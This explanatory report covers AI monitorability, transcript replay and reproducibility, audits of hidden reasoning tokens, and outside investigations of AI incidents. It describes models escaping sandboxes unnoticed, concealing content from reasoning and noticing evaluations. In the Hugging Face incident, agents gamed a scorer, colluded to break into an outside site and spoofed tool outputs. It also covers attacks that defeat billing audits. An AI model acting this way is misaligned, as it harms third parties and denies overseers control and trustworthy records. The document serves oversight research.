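A monitor can also infer deception when the model only lacked information. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. All three can involve the same actions, and telling them apart often depends on knowing what was in the model's context.

Suppose a user tells an agent not to email anyone outside the company, and compaction later drops that instruction. The agent emails a supplier and reports that it followed all the user's instructions. The report is accurate for the instructions the agent still had, but it looks like a lie to a monitor with the full history, which includes both the dropped instruction and the email that violated it.

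Such cases can cause too many false alarms even if the monitor's threshold was right in testing. Suppose that 200 of the invented service's honest runs lose an instruction this way and that the monitor flags half of them. That adds 100 false alarms to the roughly 98 from the other 9,790 honest runs, which doubles the false positive rate to about 2% even though the monitor has not changed. The extra alarms are also harder to dismiss than random ones, because each involves a real violation.

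Raw reasoning can help clear an honest model. If the agent wrote that it had no restrictions on whom to email, the instruction was probably missing from its input. Reasoning that doesn't mention the instruction is inconclusive, since a model that ignored the instruction could write the same text as one that never received it. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the input for the call in which the agent decided to send the email.

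The same problem arises when the model has an instruction that the monitor lacks. METR's experiment depended on this, because its monitors did not receive the side task. The agents were doing what METR had asked, and the monitors' job was to notice behaviour that the visible request did not explain. A commercial agent following a legitimate instruction in a hidden system prompt can look the same as those agents. If a shop's assistant steers customers away from a product because the developer told it the product was under recall, a monitor without that instruction might report manipulation.

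A false accusation of lying can also lead engineers to retrain the model when the fault was in the software that shortened its history.

### What AISI found in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) along with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

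AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A separate study, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and roughly estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

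These results weaken the argument that a model must write down its reasoning to form a dangerous plan, and so will leave traces of the plan. The argument still holds for plans that take longer to work out, but models can now do more without writing out their reasoning.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained, and presented this as good news for safety. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving content out, though they struggled to keep doing so when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following AISI's instructions, and it is unknown how often they do this in ordinary use.

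In another test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. The monitor read only their actions. In the simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. Monitors caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

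The 45% is the share of runs in the weakest sandbox in which Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed, excluding runs in which it refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% also combines the ability to get out with the ability to avoid setting off an alarm, so a model that is better at getting out would raise the figure even if monitors caught the same share of successful escapes. METR avoided this problem by calculating its catch rates only from runs in which the side task succeeded.

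### Models that consider whether they are being tested

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 believed it was being evaluated, or how often the thought changed what it did.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This method can also detect awareness that the model never writes down, which a monitor of its written reasoning would miss. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives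 little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Researchers measure the catch rates in this section in tests, so the rates in real use could be higher or lower if a model behaves or writes differently when it suspects a test. Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning is less useful to monitors when the model knows it is being monitored. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors of reasoning worked significantly better on agents that did not know about them, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

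Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, but they were open about this in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

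### The argument over preserving readable reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak and many co-authors, including researchers at competing AI companies, argued for protecting readable reasoning. They said that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to detect an intention to misbehave. On hard tasks, a model has to use the text as working memory, so some of its plan should appear there. Korbak and colleagues accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour, as every other oversight method does, and wanted developers to use it alongside other safeguards. They also warned that readable reasoning could easily disappear, and asked developers to consider how their decisions in building a model would affect it.

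Astra tested the paper's request that developers evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper, warned against a race into unmonitorability, while other researchers complained that Astra, OpenAI's own model, appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". The Next Web notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers report monitorability in a filing to the European AI Office.

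Sceptics doubt that the text deserves this much trust. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that the text a model produces before answering need not mean what it appears to mean, and that people are wrong to read it as a record of thinking. Anwar and colleagues, who want to improve reasoning rather than abandon it, note that it can look like a complete account of the model's computation because it is in ordinary language, but that training for high rewards does not guarantee that it is.

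People can doubt the hidden text and still care about losing it. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) cites Kambhampati and calls monitoring reasoning imperfect, but supports the 2025 paper and opposes techniques that make models harder to monitor.

The sceptics' objection is strongest against treating clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour. If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, METR's rates imply that a run the monitor doesn't flag has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being deceptive when the reasoning is hidden, and about a 1 in 4,700 chance when the monitor can read the raw reasoning. This improvement depends on the 80% catch rate, which would fall without any visible warning if a model left more out of its reasoning. An explicit plan to deceive is much stronger evidence of deception than clean reasoning is of good behaviour, even if the text around the plan is unfaithful, because honest runs rarely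 contain one.

The loss would also matter less if developers could manage without the reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, who disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm if developers could also block or roll back suspicious steps. The sandbox results from December suggest that monitoring actions alone was not enough in the weakest environment, though it worked much better where escape required complex actions.

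## Reproducing a result from its transcript

A published transcript is often the only public evidence of what a model did. Readers who want to check it by running the model again need more than the visible text, whether their goal is to reproduce the output word for word, estimate how often the model behaves that way, or explain a single past decision.

| Beyond the visible text | To repeat the exact output | To repeat how often a behaviour occurs | To explain one past decision |
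|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same weights, number format and server software | Same version | The version that made the decision |
| Inserted instructions and memories | Exact text | Exact text, or the rules that select it | The text present at that call |
| Earlier reasoning | Exact text, if kept | The rule for keeping or dropping it | Whatever the model still had |
| Compaction | The exact summary | Trigger, prompt and summariser | The summary then in use |
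| Tool results | As the model received them | Tools that respond in the same way | As the model received them |
| Sampling settings | Settings and random numbers | Settings | Settings |
| KV cache | How the server built and reused it | Rules for reuse after a rollback | Any state left by deleted text |

Random events outside the model can also make a rerun differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference between runs came from restoring the state. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current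 position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final score was the same in every run, so comparing only scores would not have revealed the problem.

### A replay test

Suppose an agent deleted a backup while tidying a server. The transcript contains the user's request, the tool calls and their results. The full working context also contained the model's earlier reasoning and a reminder from the harness to free disk space. A replay test can measure how much the missing text mattered.

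1. Recover the full working context of the call that produced the deletion, and set up the same model version with the same sampling settings.
2. Decide what counts as the behaviour before looking at any results. Here, it is a tool call that deletes the backup.
3. Sample 100 next tool calls from the full context, without running them.
4. Sample 100 more from the text of the transcript alone.
5. Compare how often the deletion appears.

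*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same comparison to test whether an agent failed because of how its harness managed the context. It compares single decisions because complete runs can diverge for unrelated reasons. An investigator studying multi-step behaviour must also restore the files and tools before each continuation.

Say the model deletes the backup in 30 of 100 samples from the full context and 3 of 100 from the transcript. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 0.27, and its standard error is

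√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100) ≈ 0.049,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.37. If both inputs really led to the same deletion rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a million tests.

The investigator can conclude that the missing text made the deletion more likely. To find out whether the reminder or the reasoning was responsible, they would have to restore each one separately. They should also try harmless filler of the same length, since a longer context can change a model's behaviour by itself.

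The test gives only a probability for the original decision. About 3 of the 30 deletions would be expected even without the missing text, so that text probably made the difference in about 90% of the runs that ended in a deletion. Even with the full context, the model left the backup alone in 70 samples, so the deletion was not inevitable. Someone who replayed the full context five times would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no deletion.

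A result of 30 against 28 would not show that the transcript was adequate. The confidence interval would run from about −11 to +15 percentage points, so a sizeable effect would still be possible. The second rate comes from running the model on the transcript alone, so it is not the reader's forecast *p*(*y* | *T*) defined earlier.

Replays also need an unedited control, because starting again can itself change the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether models could rescue a failed agent run by changing one action. They restored the run to the step before that action, inserted the new one and let the agent continue five times. They then subtracted the success rate of five continuations that repeated the original action, to avoid crediting the new action with successes due to chance. Before the main test, they used the same kind of control to check 143 recorded runs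 and discarded 40 whose outcomes were too unstable.

Outside developers often cannot run the full test on closed models. With Anthropic's newest models, for example, the conversation check described earlier stops developers from editing the history while keeping the reasoning that followed it.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Models usually choose each token at random, according to its probability. At a temperature of 0, they always choose the most probable token, but the output on a shared server can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

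To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions, so other users' requests can slightly change a model's probabilities even though none of their text enters the model's context. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

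The company gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company made the chip add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

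*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of graphics chips can change a model's responses and accuracy, especially if it is a reasoning model.

By 2026, two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, offered deterministic modes, but these were slow. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, SGLang's mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens a second. The paper's system generates text in the ordinary way, recomputes it in fixed-size pieces and goes back if a token differs. It runs this check only on requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pads batches to a constant size while the model writes its answer, and handled 15% to 324% more work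 than methods that fix the order of additions. Its guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats.

The existing deterministic modes also covered less than users might assume. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. With at least one setting, vLLM's and SGLang's modes each passed every test on one Llama model. On Gemma3-4B, all the deterministic configurations failed some comparisons of every kind, including those that changed the batch or reused the cache. A different score does not always change the token, but it means that exact repetition is not guaranteed. Qin and colleagues' own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they supplied a machine-checked proof of its design. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's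 deterministic mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

Deterministic inference makes it much easier to repeat an output, but only for someone who has the full input. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs still requires sampling, because with one fixed input and one fixed set of random numbers, a behaviour with a probability of 30% appears either every time or never.

### Results belong to a model and a harness together

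Even with the same model and task, a different harness can change the result by changing what enters the working context. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, on 50 command-line tasks each. It kept the task instructions, time limit and most of the system prompt the same across all 300 runs.

Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of those differences could be chance. Token use differed far more. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose harness and roughly 40 times as many, 1.15 million, in OpenCode. The number of turns was similar, so most of the extra tokens came from longer inputs or outputs at each turn, though part of the gap may reflect how the harnesses count tokens.

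In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on scores. They paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks and added two companies' own harnesses, for 66 configurations in total. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved out of the 63 from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
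|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs. A rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent suggests that Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be due to chance. GPT's 19-task lead in Pi is about 3.6 standard errors, and the change in the gap from one harness to the other is about 3.1. The evidence that the harness affects the comparison is stronger than the evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

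One pair of runs shows how a harness can make a model look less able. Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. In both the Pi and openJiuwen harnesses, it ran a command that left the image editor waiting forever. Pi set no time limit on commands, so Kimi received nothing more and failed when the task's 40 minutes ran out. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout, and Kimi then found its mistake and finished the task. The Pi transcript ends with the hanging command, so readers cannot tell from it whether Kimi would have recovered.

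*Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that changing the harness shifted one model's success rate by as much as 44 percentage points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could also reverse the ranking of models.

Some apparent differences come only from running each combination too few times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a standard set of programming tasks and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that a configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of those ten runs it came from.

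Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above one that left on time. Scores from repeated runs of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. So someone who repeats a published result once and gets a lower score learns little about whether the original was right.

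### Auditing reasoning nobody outside can read

A replay may lack the model's hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but cannot count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which proposes an auditing method called PALACE, gives an example of one request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a check in which a trusted auditor tests the count without reading all the reasoning.

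1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each token, the provider computes a hash from the token's embedding and its block's embedding. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. The provider combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and gives that final hash to the auditor. It can't change the number of tokens or their embeddings later without changing the hash.
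3. The user picks some blocks at random, 30% at first, and 10% of the tokens in each. The provider reveals their embeddings and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. A mismatch means that the data differ from what the provider committed to.
4. Two small neural networks then judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. This is meant to catch padding. If the samples fail, the user tests more blocks. If they keep failing until none are left, the auditor flags the bill, and the user can ask to see the reasoning.

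CoIn detected heavy padding more reliably than light padding. Its better version caught 94.7% of cases on average when the provider added three fake tokens for every real one, but 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. On honest reasoning, the network that compares tokens with blocks was wrong about 17% of the time, and the one that compares blocks with answers was wrong about 12% of the time. The full audit can correct some of these errors by testing more blocks, but any remaining false alarm pressures an honest provider to reveal its reasoning.

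The provider can still cheat, because its commitment does not prove that the model wrote the submitted text. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest provider and submitted repeated copies of genuine reasoning, which passed the relevance checks. On average, this added 1,469% to the token count without detection, which would raise an honest $100 bill to about $1,569. An auditor could reject exact copies, but adding a few tokens to each copy still allowed inflation of 687%.

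Hoque and colleagues also defeated two other audits. The first, PALACE, predicts the length of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, but it is trained on data that the provider supplies. They planted false examples in that data, and PALACE's estimates then rose by an average of 247% whenever an answer began with "Think harder". The second audit lets users read the reasoning and tests whether the reported token counts are plausible over many requests. They added 10,000 tokens to the reported count for every tenth request and subtracted 41 from each of the others, which raised the total by 51% without triggering the test. This was possible because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

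These attacks show what a provider could do, but not that any provider does it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 commercial services using only their responses and found behaviour consistent with inflated counts in 7. This is a reason to investigate those 7, but it does not prove that they overcharged anyone.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider does not control. Protected hardware could count tokens and sign the result, but a provider could still feed it invented reasoning, so the evidence has to show that the model produced the text. To show this, the model could run inside protected hardware, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, or an independent party could repeat the request. The repeated result would be easier to interpret if inference were deterministic. Even a correct token count would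 not reveal what the reasoning contained, so it could not supply the text missing from a replay test.

### What to disclose

Li and colleagues give a good example of disclosure. They list the version of each harness, its tools and turn limit, when it compacts the history, and which company served each model. They also report that DeepSeek's service used another model to process the images in four tasks. They released all 6,204 scored runs.

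Others can repeat a benchmark or safety result much more easily if its authors disclose:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs;
- the harness version, tools, time limits and handling of errors;
- the system prompt, tool descriptions, reminders and memories, with a note of anything withheld or unknown;
- whether earlier reasoning stayed in the context, and when, how and with which model the harness compacted the history;
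- the sampling settings, reasoning effort and, for exact repetition, the random seed, hardware and server software;
- tool results as the model received them, and the starting state of the files and tools;
- the number of runs, including failures and reruns, and how the authors chose the transcripts they published.

Compaction settings matter even when scores look stable, because compaction can remove rules an agent was given without lowering its score. Timing can matter too, since the Claude Code bug that staff struggled to reproduce appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

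Authors who use hosted models may be unable to disclose everything. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified the model names in their tests, but the hosting services chose the exact build, and the researchers have no record of which one they got. Reporting the test dates at least helps later readers judge whether the service may have changed.

The number of runs is especially important for a safety transcript. An alarming conversation may be typical of the model or the only one of its kind in 1,000 attempts, and readers can't tell which from the text. Authors should therefore report how often the behaviour occurred, with a confidence interval. They should also count unfinished runs, because an average over finished runs alone can favour a configuration that often fails to finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the tested combinations of task and configuration finished in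 some repeated runs but not in others.

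## What auditors and incident investigators can read

Anyone can publish the settings of their own tests, but only the provider of a closed model can release its raw reasoning and the logs of internal runs. Outsiders who want to know why such a model misbehaved depend on what the provider gives them.

| Access | What an outsider can find out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model responds to a request, and how often | What shaped an earlier answer; how unreleased models behave |
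| Reasoning summaries | Roughly how the model approached a task | Whether the summary left out something important |
| Raw reasoning from selected runs | What the model wrote about its plans and reasons | Whether those runs are typical |
| Full internal logs | What happened, in what order and in how many runs | What would have happened under other conditions |
| Ability to rerun the model | Which text made a behaviour more likely | Whether that text decided one particular run |

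Someone can have one of these kinds of access without the others. Anyone can rerun a public model without seeing its reasoning. Investigators may get detailed logs of a model that nobody can run any more, as did the researchers who studied OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string, called the flag. Agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many went on to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study what the agents had written.

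METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators had a copy of the board and a set of transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

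| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Not yet known |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | As before | About 30% of activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Added every ExploitGym run by the two models that mentioned the board's location | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

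To estimate the coverage, METR took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, it found the author of only 3 out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched in more detail and found 6, and a larger test led to the 30% estimate. With the final set, METR identified the likely author of all but one of 100 messages. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, a result this good would have occurred about 4% of the time. The set covered less of the agents' activity because many transcripts had pieces missing.

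From the larger set, METR learned on its third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. METR had previously thought it was a stage of a project.

### Who read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, and the researchers read selected passages. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

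Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private project under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another analysis agent wrote that the first report might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

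METR noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have caught any. Its findings are therefore more reliable about obvious behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, than about the absence of subtle deception.

### What the reasoning revealed about motive

In July, after OpenAI's first disclosure, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded from the raw reasoning that their main motive was different.

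Many of the agents had impossible tasks because they could not obtain the flag through the intended weakness. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag instead. But they expected a scoring model to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR believes that OpenAI never ran this check and that the calculated flag would have passed.

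METR had an analysis agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. A record of another agent's run could reveal both a solution and how the scorer worked, so the two motives are hard to separate, and a log of actions alone would have been weak evidence for either.

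The reasoning also recorded actions the agents considered but did not take. METR found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting a human, and none in which one tried to do so. At least one agent refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An agent's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Investigators could test the scorer explanation by rerunning the agents, telling some of them that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag, and comparing how many in each group joined the attack. METR could not do this with the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

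### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent also received the false output, so the transcript matched its working context but not what happened on the machine.

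All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. METR could not rule out better-hidden ones, but if they existed, it would have expected to see some that were only moderately well hidden. A search for attempts by the agents to falsify their reasoning found none.

When an agent's software environment was reset, its latest steps disappeared from both the transcript and its context, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

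The board was also an imperfect record. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they had altered the copy significantly. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record their systems' actions as critical to security.

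### Questions outside the investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, all about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. Nor did it examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. METR could not have settled these matters by reading the July transcripts more thoroughly.

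OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it noted in the report any other redactions that were important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment, but it knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

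### A false tip and a two-month delay

Investigators can also have a complete record and still learn of an incident late. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

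Some record of the action must have survived, because Anthropic could later identify the model, the website and what Claude had done. But that doesn't prove that a clear transcript sat unread for two months. A monitor may have read the transcript and missed the problem, especially if nothing in the text showed that the police website was real and not part of the test. The delay also includes the time between finding the tip and reporting it. Investigators could tell these explanations apart if they knew when the system saved the transcript, when a monitor first read it, when a person recognised the problem, and when Anthropic told the police.

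Some records go unread even after an incident is known. METR's researchers searched the OpenAI transcripts but did not have time to fully study the results on team structures and on evading security checks.

### From finished models to embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was also never meant for release, so pre-release testing might have missed it.

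Evaluators' access to reasoning also varied by model. For the monitoring tests it published in January 2026, METR had raw reasoning from GPT-5 but only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning.

Companies had already begun to show evaluators more of their internal evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, it received unredacted drafts and other non-public evidence, some of it only in conversation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again drew on an unredacted report and described the redactions in the public version. Reviewers with this access can assess a company's argument, but they still depend on the company to choose and describe most of the evidence.

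Direct access to models and their reasoning expanded in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR and Redwood later tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. Both efforts found new vulnerabilities.

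On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team now has access like that of employees. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but it cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

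In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, METR could state its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

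METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. METR's conclusions were not subject to a veto, but outsiders still cannot check them against that evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

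Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the reasoning involved would be detectable. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

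OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise. An agreed scope may be enough to check particular evaluations, but it is less suited to finding a problem that nobody thought to include. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR learned only after starting work that it needed more transcripts.

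### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Privacy was a smaller obstacle in the Hugging Face investigation than it would be in most audits, because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests. Ordinary users' sessions contain more personal information. Panfilov and colleagues found passwords and private details in published reasoning, and an auditor might read similar material. Some of those details did not appear in the visible conversation, so users could not find them by checking their screens before sharing a session.

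As a compromise, software can search all the sessions on the provider's servers while people read only a small sample. This limits how much personal information the auditors see, but it makes them rely on the software's judgement, which was a weak point in METR's investigation.

Anthropic gives two reasons for sharing some information with evaluators but not the public. The information could help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, like details of computing resources and training. As with hidden reasoning, these are better reasons to keep material from the public than from a few evaluators bound by confidentiality. The public has to trust those evaluators, so it matters whether they are financially independent and can say what the company withheld.

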